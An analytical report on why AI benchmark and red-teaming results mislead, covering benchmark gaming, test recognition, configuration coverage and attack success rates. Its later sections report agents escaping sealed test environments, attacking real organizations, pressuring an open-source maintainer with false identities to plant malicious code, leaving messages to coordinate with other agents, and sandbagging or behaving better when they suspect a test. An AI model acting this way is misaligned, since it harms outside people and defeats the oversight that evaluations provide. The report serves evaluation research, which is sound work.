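Developers may be able to raise METR's time horizon with the same kind of training. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models' horizons were between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. Descriptions of the tasks are public, and most of those in this range involve hacking contests or machine learning. A developer that trained a model more on these two kinds of task would probably lengthen its horizon. The post doesn't accuse any company of doing this to improve its place on METR's chart, since companies have commercial reasons to improve those skills.

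The post also suggests that a developer could lower its model's horizon by avoiding a subject in training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six tasks between two and four hours long, most of which were hacking contests. The post tentatively attributes this to Anthropic being careful about training on hacking, but it has no direct evidence, and six failures are too few to provide much.

When a suite measures a dangerous capability, training on similar tasks can make the model more dangerous. A model that has practiced on thousands of capture-the-flag tasks is probably better at finding the same kinds of weaknesses in real systems. Its higher score would accurately reflect that skill, and would be misleading only if taken as evidence of a broader one, such as planning a long attack on a defended network.

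### Releasing the best-scoring variant

Developers often have several candidate versions of a new model. If they test all of them and release the one with the highest score, part of that score is luck. If the versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 11 points on the Arena's scale, the highest of 10 scores will be about 17 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 about 22. Testers can detect this by running the winner again and seeing its score fall.

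Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test versions privately and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. To gauge the possible effect, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a gap of that size is ordinary chance variation. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

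The paper also simulated the gain, but it gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size, which depends on how much the versions differ.

Choosing the highest-scoring version also brings a real improvement if some versions are better than others. Suppose their true abilities have a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is again 11. The highest-scoring of 27 versions will score about 46 points above the average version, of which about 35 points are real and 11 are luck. The real gain is in winning Arena votes, however, and may not carry over to other uses.

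Renewing the questions doesn't prevent this kind of selection, which happens on Chatbot Arena even though it isn't a fixed suite and people ask new questions every day. Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing every submitted version's score and limiting how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete in the Arena, so they have an interest in rules that would hold back larger rivals. The experiment with identical copies supports these rules despite that interest.

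### Publishing only the good results

A company can mislead without changing its model by choosing which scores to report. Suppose two equally capable models take ten benchmarks, and the gap between their scores varies from one benchmark to another with a standard deviation of four points. If each company publishes only the five benchmarks on which its model compares best, each will appear to lead by about three points on average. A sign of this selective reporting is that the companies publish results for different benchmarks.

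*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compared published results for Indian models with those of four leading models from elsewhere. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, had reported scores of 90.6 on MMLU and 98.6 on MATH-500, two older tests that developers of the leading models no longer report. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, it scored 11.2, compared with 64.7 for Claude Opus 5. No Indian model had a published score on the two most recent ARC-AGI tests.

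A missing score doesn't prove that a model would have done badly. The company may not have run the test, or may have had other reasons not to publish the result. Dropping a benchmark can be the right decision, as when OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified. Readers can limit the comparison to tests that both companies report, though this may leave very few.

### Recognizing a test

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions about where each came from. It measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in the study from each of Anthropic,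 OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's other models.

An earlier study, by Needham and colleagues in 2025, reported scores of up to 0.83 across nine models, and up to 0.95 when the transcripts showed models working as agents. Comparing the two studies doesn't show how fast recognition is improving, because their transcripts and questions differed.

Li and colleagues also found that the measurement is easy to distort. Which model wrote a real-use transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed, and every model that judged the transcripts rated Claude's as more like real use. A researcher who took most real-use examples from Claude could therefore mistake a reaction to its writing style for recognition of tests. The choice of questions also matters, since those that work well for one model can work poorly for another.

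Asking a model about a transcript is likely to overstate how often it would consider, unprompted, that it was being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that a model's answer doesn't reveal whether it recognized the test while doing the original task. Counting spontaneous remarks in the model's written reasoning is likely to understate it, because a model can notice something without writing it down. Li and colleagues cite a study by Apollo Research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet discussed evaluations in up to a third of the runs where it schemed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

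It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites research in which adding or removing thoughts about a test changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites a 2026 study that found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection between detecting a test and behaving differently, but its detailed study of behavior covers one model.

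Other researchers report that models which mention being tested also behave more safely. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies linking such spontaneous remarks to more refusals and inflated safety scores. Bharadwaj summarizes work by the research company Goodfire and AISI that reached a similar conclusion about newer open-weight models. A correlation alone wouldn't prove that recognizing a test causes the refusals, because the most blatant scenarios are probably both the easiest to recognize and the ones a model would refuse anyway.

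If recognition does change behavior, the effect on a score can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it believes a situation is real and 1% of the time when it suspects a test. It recognizes 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real situations for tests. A suite will measure a misbehavior rate of 2.8%, while the rate in real use is 8.2%. A second model that differs only in recognizing 50% of tests will get 5.5%. The suite will make the second model look almost twice as bad as the first, although they behave identically in real use.

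### How well the remedies work

The usual remedies are mainly defenses against contamination. The table gives the sign of each route and a remedy that addresses it.

| How the score rises | Sign | What helps | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items leak into training data | Worse results on new items of equal difficulty | Held-out sets, new parallel items | Repeating the test on the same items |
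| Training on similar tasks | Little gain on other tests of the same ability | Different kinds of test | Keeping the items secret |
| Releasing the best-scoring variant | The score falls on a retest | Counting every variant, retesting the winner | Renewing the items |
| Publishing only good results | Companies report different lists | A required list of tests | Checking the published scores |
| Exploiting a faulty grader | Passes that a human reviewer rejects | Reading transcripts, repairing graders | Keeping the items secret |
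| Recognizing the test | Different behavior in more realistic settings | More realistic tests | Adding more items of the same style |

Held-out sets are rarely completely secret, because anyone who tests a model through a company's server has to send the company the questions. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k. They thought companies usually don't train on such requests, but kept back a few extra problems in case the others leaked.

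*Canary strings* are distinctive sequences of characters that test authors put in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. A canary works only if the developer filters for it and it stays with the questions. Someone who discusses a question on a forum will probably leave the string out. Canaries also couldn't have fully protected SWE-bench Verified, because its solutions were public as ordinary software fixes before the benchmark existed. OpenAI recommends filtering for canaries and putting test files behind a password. A canary can also help detect contamination, because a model that can complete the string has probably seen the file.

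With *delayed release*, test authors keep the items secret but commit to publishing them later. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k once three open-source models of different origins scored 95%, or in June 2025, whichever came first. This partly answers the objection that outsiders can't repeat a secret test. After the release, they can inspect the questions and check old scores, but secrecy no longer protects new models' scores from contamination.

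*New parallel items* provide the most direct evidence of contamination, but they take a lot of work. Even for school arithmetic, the GSM1k project started with 2,108 draft problems to get 1,205 usable ones. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that good replacement items become more expensive as models improve, because fewer experts can write questions that challenge the best models. Their data come from micro1, a platform for this kind of expert labor. They recommend keeping the current questions secret while publishing the procedures for writing and choosing them.

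Small suites can't detect contamination reliably, even by comparing scores on old and new items. With about 1,200 old and 1,200 new problems and a score near 80%, a drop of a little over 3 points from old to new is enough to rule out chance. With 71 old and 71 new hacking tasks and a score near 50%, the drop would have to be about 16 points, so a leak that raised the old score by 10 points would usually go unnoticed.

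### Is the suite spoiled, or only solved?

Scores on a saturated suite can still be accurate if the top models have learned the skill it measures, whereas scores on a spoiled suite no longer reflect that skill. Testing the models on new parallel items of equal difficulty can help to distinguish the two. If models still solve nearly all of them, they have probably learned that kind of task, but if scores drop sharply, they had probably memorized many of the old items. This could help to settle the question about Armadin's hacking agents raised at the beginning, although practice on similar puzzles could still hide a lack of broader skill.

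Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, questioned whether keeping test data private prevents saturation. Their February 2026 study covered 60 text-based benchmarks, of which 56 were public and four were private. They compared the best score on each benchmark, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, and calculated

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is 1 when the scores are equal and approaches 0 when they are far apart relative to SE. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high or very high saturation. They found no significant difference between public and private benchmarks.

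That result is weak evidence about private test sets because the study included only four. If two of the four had been saturated, the 95% interval for the true saturation rate would have run from about 7% to 93%. The study also measured how closely scores bunch together, whereas the main purpose of a private set is to prevent contamination. A private set can do that perfectly and still saturate as models improve. The study is a good reason not to expect secrecy to delay saturation, but it doesn't show that secrecy fails to prevent contamination.

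The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the error. They used the square root of the number of items, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. For example, if the best model scores 90% on a 400-item suite and the fifth-best scores 86%, their formula uses 20 items and gives an index of 0.86 (high saturation). With all 400 items, the index would be 0.05 (low). When the researchers used the full number of items, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category out of five.

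The study found that benchmarks with more items were less saturated. This partly follows from the formula, which uses a smaller standard error for larger benchmarks. The study also found that 54.5% of benchmarks over five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those up to two years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that developers optimize for a familiar benchmark over time. However, general improvement would produce the same pattern, because models have had more years to improve since an older benchmark was released.

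### When a spoiled suite still ranks models correctly

Esposito and Zhang treat a score as the sum of true quality, a bias and random noise. Extra items can reduce the noise but don't remove the bias. If contamination adds the same number of points to every model, the ranking stays correct. Suppose model A would score 80% without contamination and model B 76%. Adding three points to both leaves A ahead by four, but adding eight points only to B puts B ahead by four.

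The GSM1k results contain both cases. The leading models had little bias, so comparisons among them were fairly reliable. A comparison between one of them and a model from a heavily affected family could be wrong by several points. A suite can therefore still distinguish a strong model from a much weaker one after it has stopped being useful for choosing between models of similar ability.

As with the repair of Terminal-Bench, a correct ranking doesn't show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. The trend line can also be wrong if the bias grows over time. Newer models' training data may contain more copies of an old suite and more tasks like those in it. If that adds two points a year to their scores, a true improvement of eight points a year will look like ten.

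### Which way the errors go

Developers want high scores on most benchmarks, but on a suite for a dangerous capability, a high score can lead to extra safeguards or a delayed release. A company therefore has a reason to prompt the model carelessly, report the lowest of several runs or leave related material out of training. The model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Test items that leak into the training data raise the score instead. If a leak raises the score by 5 points and careless prompting lowers it by 15, the result is 10 points too low, and an auditor who finds only the leak will conclude that the model is less dangerous than its score suggests.

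Companies use coding benchmarks both to advertise their models and to track dangerous capabilities. OpenAI, for example, advertised its scores on SWE-bench Verified, and says that tracking progress in coding is part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities. Companies have a commercial incentive to raise their scores. At first this makes a safety assessment err towards caution, because the model looks more capable than it is. But once the inflation is widely known, a company can dismiss an alarming result as contamination. Removing known leaks and faulty graders before testing a new model would make that excuse harder to use.

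On a propensity suite, every developer wants a low rate of misbehavior, and most errors also lower the measured rate. A model that has trained on the same or similar scenarios may learn to behave well only in those situations. Choosing the variant with the lowest rate makes the released model look safer than it is. A model may also look safer than it is because it recognizes the test. Some errors raise the rate instead. For example, AISI thinks simulation awareness may have caused the attacks by GPT-6 Astra. In one of its audits, Anthropic chose the main case studies from transcripts in which the model didn't mention being in an evaluation, which excludes only the obvious cases of test recognition.

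## What a fixed suite leaves untested

Even if no developer trains on a suite or games its graders, the suite tests a model in only a few of the ways people could use it. A model that behaves well with the suite's tasks, tools and settings may behave badly with others.

### Counting the configurations

Suppose an agent has 12 tools that can each be on or off. It can run in 8 harnesses, with 5 kinds of user and 20 combinations of other settings. That makes 2¹² × 8 × 5 × 20 = 3,276,800 configurations, and 1,000 tests, each in a different one, would cover 0.03% of them. Most suites cover far fewer, because testers normally run every item in the same harness with the same settings. The count also excludes differences in the tasks and in what happens earlier in a long run.

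Software testers have the same problem. *SeqTG* (2026), which presents a method for generating software tests, explains that some faults appear only when several settings interact, and that companies often settle for covering every pair of setting values. *FairSense* (2025), which uses this technique to simulate machine-learning systems, gives an example in which 12 configurations cover every pair of values for ten on-off settings. Trying every combination would take 1,024.

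In the agent example, covering every pair of options would take at least 160 configurations, because there are 8 × 20 pairs of harness and setting. Covering every group of three would take at least 800, and every group of four at least 1,600. So 1,000 well-chosen tests might expose most failures that depend on two or three conditions, but they would miss some that depend on four.

That is much better than 0.03% suggests, but it assumes that a failure appears the first time someone tests the right combination, which is often untrue of agents. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes coverage measures for agent tests, points out that calling a tool once with a trivial input counts towards tool coverage as much as using it in many different ways.

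Testers also can't cover conditions they haven't listed, and those that arise during a run are especially hard to list. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) measured how much of the code in agent harnesses is covered by the harnesses' own tests. Of 98 conditions in the code that coordinates an agent's work, the tests fully covered 14 and left 62 uncovered. Such conditions often depend on what has already happened in the run, which is hard to recreate in a test.

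### What a clean result shows

If a model passes 300 random tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate p is about 1%, the solution of (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit.

The limit on the failure rate applies only to the distribution the testers drew from. Items in a suite are rarely drawn at random from any distribution, because testers choose tasks they can build and grade. If all 300 tests use one harness, the results set no limit on the failure rate in another.

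A limit of 1% is also too loose when the failure is rare and serious. If one configuration in 100,000 fails, 1,000 random tests will find a failure only about 1% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding one would take about 300,000 tests. But a service that handles a million runs a day, spread over the same configurations, would fail about ten times a day.

The share of configurations that fail can also be very different from the share of runs that fail. If one in 100,000 configurations fails, that is about 33 of the 3.3 million in the example. Failures could be common if one of those 33 is the default in a popular product. If ordinary users never choose any of them, there might be no accidents, though an attacker could still choose one deliberately.

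Some real failures are about this rare. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. In each, a Claude model had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment and gained unauthorized access to a real organization. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have only about a 2% chance of including one. With so few incidents, the 95% interval for the rate is wide, from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000.

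### When search does better than random testing

Anthropic's incidents had a common cause. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the environment gave it access. Someone who knew about the mistake could have tested only in environments that had it, and would probably have seen incidents much more often than once in 47,000 runs. Search has an advantage when failures cluster like this, because testers can use each failure or near miss to decide where to look next.

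Suppose a failure occurs only when 17 yes-or-no conditions are all set the right way, which is one of 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible configurations. Random testing would take about 131,000 tests on average to find it. But if each correct setting also makes the model behave slightly worse in a way the tester can see, the tester can change one condition at a time, keep the changes that worsen the behavior, and reach the failure in at most 18 tests. Real models are noisy, so each test might have to be run ten times, which would raise the maximum to 180.

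Adaptive search loses its advantage without those partial signs. A model that behaves normally until it meets one exact trigger is like a combination lock, which gives no hint when 16 of its 17 settings are right. Search also does poorly when failures are isolated, because finding one doesn't help find the next. Even when failures cluster, testers who start in the wrong place may use all their tests on one group and miss a worse one elsewhere. A search that finds nothing therefore doesn't produce a limit like the one from 300 random tests, and testers have to report it differently.

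### Behavior outside the score

In July 2026, AISI found serious misbehavior in a test that wasn't designed to detect it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared an existing simulated network with a new one in 122 runs across seven models. The agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI gave them access to the live internet and had the developers' misuse filters switched off, because it wanted to measure what the models could do at their best.

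AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organizations, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. One agent also left messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused what it left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

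A score for solving the challenge would not have recorded any of this. AISI discovered it on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system. Staff then reviewed all the runs. Nobody was searching adaptively, though the case can be a good argument for open-ended testing. The agents had a set challenge, as in an ordinary suite, but the environment was open and people read the transcripts, and those were the important differences. Testers could therefore find some unexpected behavior by reading the transcripts they already have from fixed suites.

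The incident also shows how much a clean result depends on the number of runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would get through nine independent runs without misbehaving about 12% of the time.

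Mythos 5's rate of 21% is uncertain too, because the runs were not independent. AISI says the actions "clustered into a few connected behaviours", mostly from one sustained effort by one agent. Several conditions also had to coincide: open internet access, a very hard task and no explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behavior is in other circumstances.

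Once testers know about a failure like this, they can look for similar ones. AISI did this when it based its later supply-chain scenarios on past incidents. Without a known failure to work from, a tester would have had little reason to try that combination of conditions.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organization disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI. In Anthropic's three incidents, according to Help Net Security, the models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized this and kept attacking. Mythos 5 also recognized it, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. A grader that only checks for a flag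 can't distinguish between these reactions, even though the differences matter a great deal for safety.

Some suites also miss harmful behavior because they score each request separately. In a July 2025 talk, *Dynamic & Stateful Evals of Safety on the Frontier*, Wong discussed covert attacks spread over several steps, which are almost impossible to detect one request at a time. He proposed a benchmark for them, so a fixed suite can fill this gap once somebody has noticed it. He also described an adaptive method that generates new test data to find weaknesses that existing benchmarks may not cover.

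However, open environments put outsiders at risk. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI has since resumed most of its testing with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. These changes were necessary, but they give agents fewer opportunities to do something unexpected, so the new tests may reveal less about how models behave with unrestricted access.

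### How much a default score can miss

A suite can also miss abilities that a model shows only with better elicitation. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the effect of a larger token budget on its narrow cyber tasks. The best models had an 80% time horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is uncertain because the longest task takes only 12 hours, but the difference is still large. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and none finished "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million.

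According to AISI, a low token cap stops the longest tasks first because they need more tokens. Doubling the time a task takes a human multiplies the tokens an agent needs by about 1.6 to 2. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the testing company Irregular, also concluded that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do.

The gap is much smaller in some subjects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models larger budgets on five benchmarks and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table shows the average gains in points.

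| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

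The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together. The FrontierMath sample has only 12 problems. Gains on the two coding benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets were already large, but on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, using more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference.

The gains from repeated answers count a model's best answer even if the model can't identify it. That is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can check each answer, but less so in biology, where checking a model's advice may take weeks of laboratory work. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the software gave the model feedback on whether each one was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't.

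McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple, general methods, so a determined team could probably find larger gaps. Changing the harness can have an even greater effect. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which one model's score on a small coding suite varied by nearly 48 points between harnesses.

### Can a small suite still rank models?

Defenders of fixed suites can reply that a suite doesn't need to cover the whole space of tasks. A school exam covers a small part of the syllabus but can still show which students know more. If better models do better on almost all tasks, a modest sample should be enough to rank them and to show when a new model is a big improvement.

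*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this reply. The paper tests whether part of a benchmark can predict the results of the whole, using eight benchmarks and 33 harnesses. Keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The best selection method ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly, even when the agents used harnesses that had played no part in choosing the tasks. It was much worse at predicting their scores. It explained 90% of the variation in scores in the easiest test, but only 65% with new harnesses.

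However, the study's goal was to predict the ranking on the full version of the same benchmark, which also covers only a small part of the configuration space. The study ranked combinations of model and harness, so its results don't show whether a model would keep its place in a different harness.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined that question with about 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks, as well as a second collection of results. They calculated the reliability of a ranking, which is close to 1 when it reflects lasting differences between models and close to 0 when it mostly reflects the conditions of the test:

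reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_task/n + V_harness/k + V_rest/(nk))

Here n is the number of tasks and k the number of harnesses. V_model is the variance due to lasting differences between models. V_task and V_harness measure how much particular tasks and harnesses favor some models over others, and V_rest covers everything else. Adding tasks reduces the second and fourth terms of the denominator, but not V_harness/k.

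Hardy and colleagues found reliability between 0.94 and 0.99 when they ranked fixed combinations of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 when they ranked the models themselves. The lowest figure was for Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 web-browsing tasks, and unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise it only from 0.148 to 0.153. Adding harnesses would help much more. If reliability were 0.15 with one harness and unlimited tasks, averaging over ten harnesses would divide the remaining 0.85 of the variance by ten and raise reliability to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.085), or about 0.64.

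These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The agreement between rankings from different harnesses was 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, with an interval from almost zero to 0.58, and 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, so the reply works much better for some suites than for others. A more varied suite also helps, since spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

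Changing the harness can change the order in which models rank. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that adding a single search assistant to otherwise identical software reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o tied with the stronger of two Claude models in one harness and finished behind both in another, though the comparison used only 15 tasks, so chance could explain the change. Testers can't easily avoid the problem by finding one harness that suits every model. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four harnesses with four models and found that the ranking of the harnesses depended on the model and the benchmark.

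The reply is stronger when testers compare new models with old ones. Even with a low token cap, AISI's cyber suite usually shows the right direction of change, though it underestimates the size. Among models released over the past year, the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, a difference that would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so a rising average can hide declines in some abilities.

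None of this helps detect a change in behavior that the suite doesn't score. A new model could be much more willing to deceive strangers than its predecessor and still get the same result on a set of hacking puzzles. Models can also rank differently in different situations. GPT-6 Astra looked safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's office tests but more dangerous in AISI's hacking scenarios. Someone with only the office results could have ranked the two correctly for office work and still chosen the more dangerous model for security work.

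## Reproducing the results of red-teaming and elicitation

Adaptive search can find failures that a fixed suite misses, but another team may not be able to repeat the result. The difficulty depends on what the testers claim. That a particular failure exists is the easiest claim to check, because the testers can store the transcript. Failure rates are harder to check because they depend on the number of tries, the attacker and the judge, so a second team has to match all three. That a search found nothing is the hardest claim to check, because there is no attack to replay and the second team has to repeat the search.

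### Showing that a failure exists

If a red team gets a model to do something forbidden, the transcript shows that it happened at least once. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism of attack success rates. An outsider who trusts the log has to decide only whether the output was harmful.

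To reproduce the failure, the outsider needs the same snapshot, settings and filters as for any rerun, plus every message and tool result up to the point of failure. Resending only the attacker's messages may not work, because if the model gives a different first answer, the later messages no longer fit the conversation.

Even an exact replay can fail by chance. If an attack works 5% of the time, ten replays will all fail about 60% of the time. Testers should therefore report how many times they tried an attack as well as how often it worked.

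Replays also go out of date when a developer fixes the weakness. VentureBeat reports that outside testers' success rate against GPT-5 was 89% at first and fell below 1% within two weeks of patching. A replay after the patch can't refute the first result. It also can't show that the weakness is gone, because the patch may block only the attacks that OpenAI knew about. Testers would have to search again to find out whether the weakness remains.

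### How the number of tries changes a rate

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports results from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. The attacks try to make an agent break its rules while it uses tools, for instance by hiding instructions in an email. Gray Swan collected them from an online arena where thousands of experts attack models, and kept a subset that worked on several models. According to The Decoder, which took the values from Anthropic's chart, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. VentureBeat says the same figures are for coding, but Anthropic's coding results come from another test and show much lower success rates.

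If every try had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 4.7% with one try would imply 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or 38%, with ten and 99% with 100. The real rates are lower because some targets are much harder to break than others. Suppose 37% of the targets withstand every attack and each of the rest is broken on 7.5% of tries. The rates after 1, 10 and 100 tries would then be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly the published ones, and more tries would not raise the rate further. But if each hard target were broken once in 2,000 tries, the rates would be nearly the same up to 100 tries (4.7%, 34% and 65%) and would reach 78% after 1,000. We can't tell from the published figures which case is closer to the truth.

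The number of tries can change which model looks safer. Suppose every attack on model A has a 1% chance of working, while attacks on model B always work on 3% of targets and never on the rest. With one try per target, A looks safer because its attack success rate is 1% and B's is 3%. With 100 tries, A's rate rises to 63% while B's stays at 3%. Testers should report the rate for several numbers of tries, because real attackers differ in how many they make. VentureBeat points out that a mass campaign may try each victim once, whereas a hostile government may try thousands of variations on one target.

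Researchers have sometimes compared attack success rates measured with very different numbers of responses per request. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The study generated 392 responses to each request for the first method and judged the most promising one, but judged a single response for the second. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses about 98% of the time, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

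They also asked an older open model, Llama 2 7B Chat, each forbidden question 50 times with no attack and the model's randomness turned up. It answered 83% of the questions at least once. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on that model, with about the same number of tries. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but it suggests that much of an attack's apparent power can come from repetition. Giving plain requests the same number of tries is a useful control.

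### Counting successes against an adaptive attacker

Anthropic tested coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failed attempts. The table gives the success rates without additional safeguards.

| Model and reasoning setting | Coding, 1 try | Coding, 200 tries | Computer use, 1 try | Computer use, 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, extended | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
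| Claude Opus 4.5, standard | 0.7% | 17.5% | 0.7% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, extended | 17.7% | 70.0% | 14.2% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | 29.9% | 87.5% | 28.4% | 85.7% |

Anthropic doesn't give the number of scenarios or a margin of error in its tables. The coding rates after 200 tries are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 scenarios, and the computer-use rates are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which would fit 14. With only 14 scenarios, a result of zero would mean, at 95% confidence, that the same attacker could still succeed in up to about 19% of similar scenarios. Anthropic says this result fully saturated the benchmark and plans to develop stronger attacks.

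A small number of scenarios would also explain an odd result for Sonnet 4.5. With Anthropic's safeguards switched on, its computer-use rate after 200 tries rose from 85.7% to 92.9%, which would be a difference of one scenario. The gap between Opus and Sonnet is far too large to explain this way.

An attack success rate also depends on which attacks testers count in the total. In its browser test, Anthropic divides the successful attacks by those each model encountered, because models take different routes through a website. Suppose testers plant 1,000 attacks. Model A encounters 800, of which eight succeed, and model B encounters 200, of which four succeed. B's rate per encounter is 2%, twice A's, but its rate per planted attack is 0.4%, half of A's. B may be less resistant to attacks and still have fewer succeed against it, because it gets less done and so encounters fewer.

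### Judging what counts as a success

A judge that makes different mistakes on different models can create a gap that doesn't exist. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it recognizes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both succeed half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured success rates are 46% and 60% if the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. They cite researchers whose judges often mistook Claude 2.1's safe answers for harmful ones but rarely did so with other models. Testers therefore need to check the judge separately on each model they compare.

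Testers also have to agree on which requests are harmful. In the study of 17 attack methods, attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often, over 80% of the time, with requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that of the ten requests in this category, one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibits, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Another team could therefore reproduce the success rate and still learn little about safety.

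*Thumb on the scale* (2026), which borrows methods from the judging of war games, recommends reporting the AI judge's exact snapshot, provider, settings and harness. It also recommends grading the items again, once with the same judge and once with a judge from another developer, and reporting the share of rulings that change each time. Changes when the same judge regrades are mostly noise, but if the other developer's judge changes rulings mainly in one direction, at least one of the two judges is biased.

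### Who searched, what they knew and when they stopped

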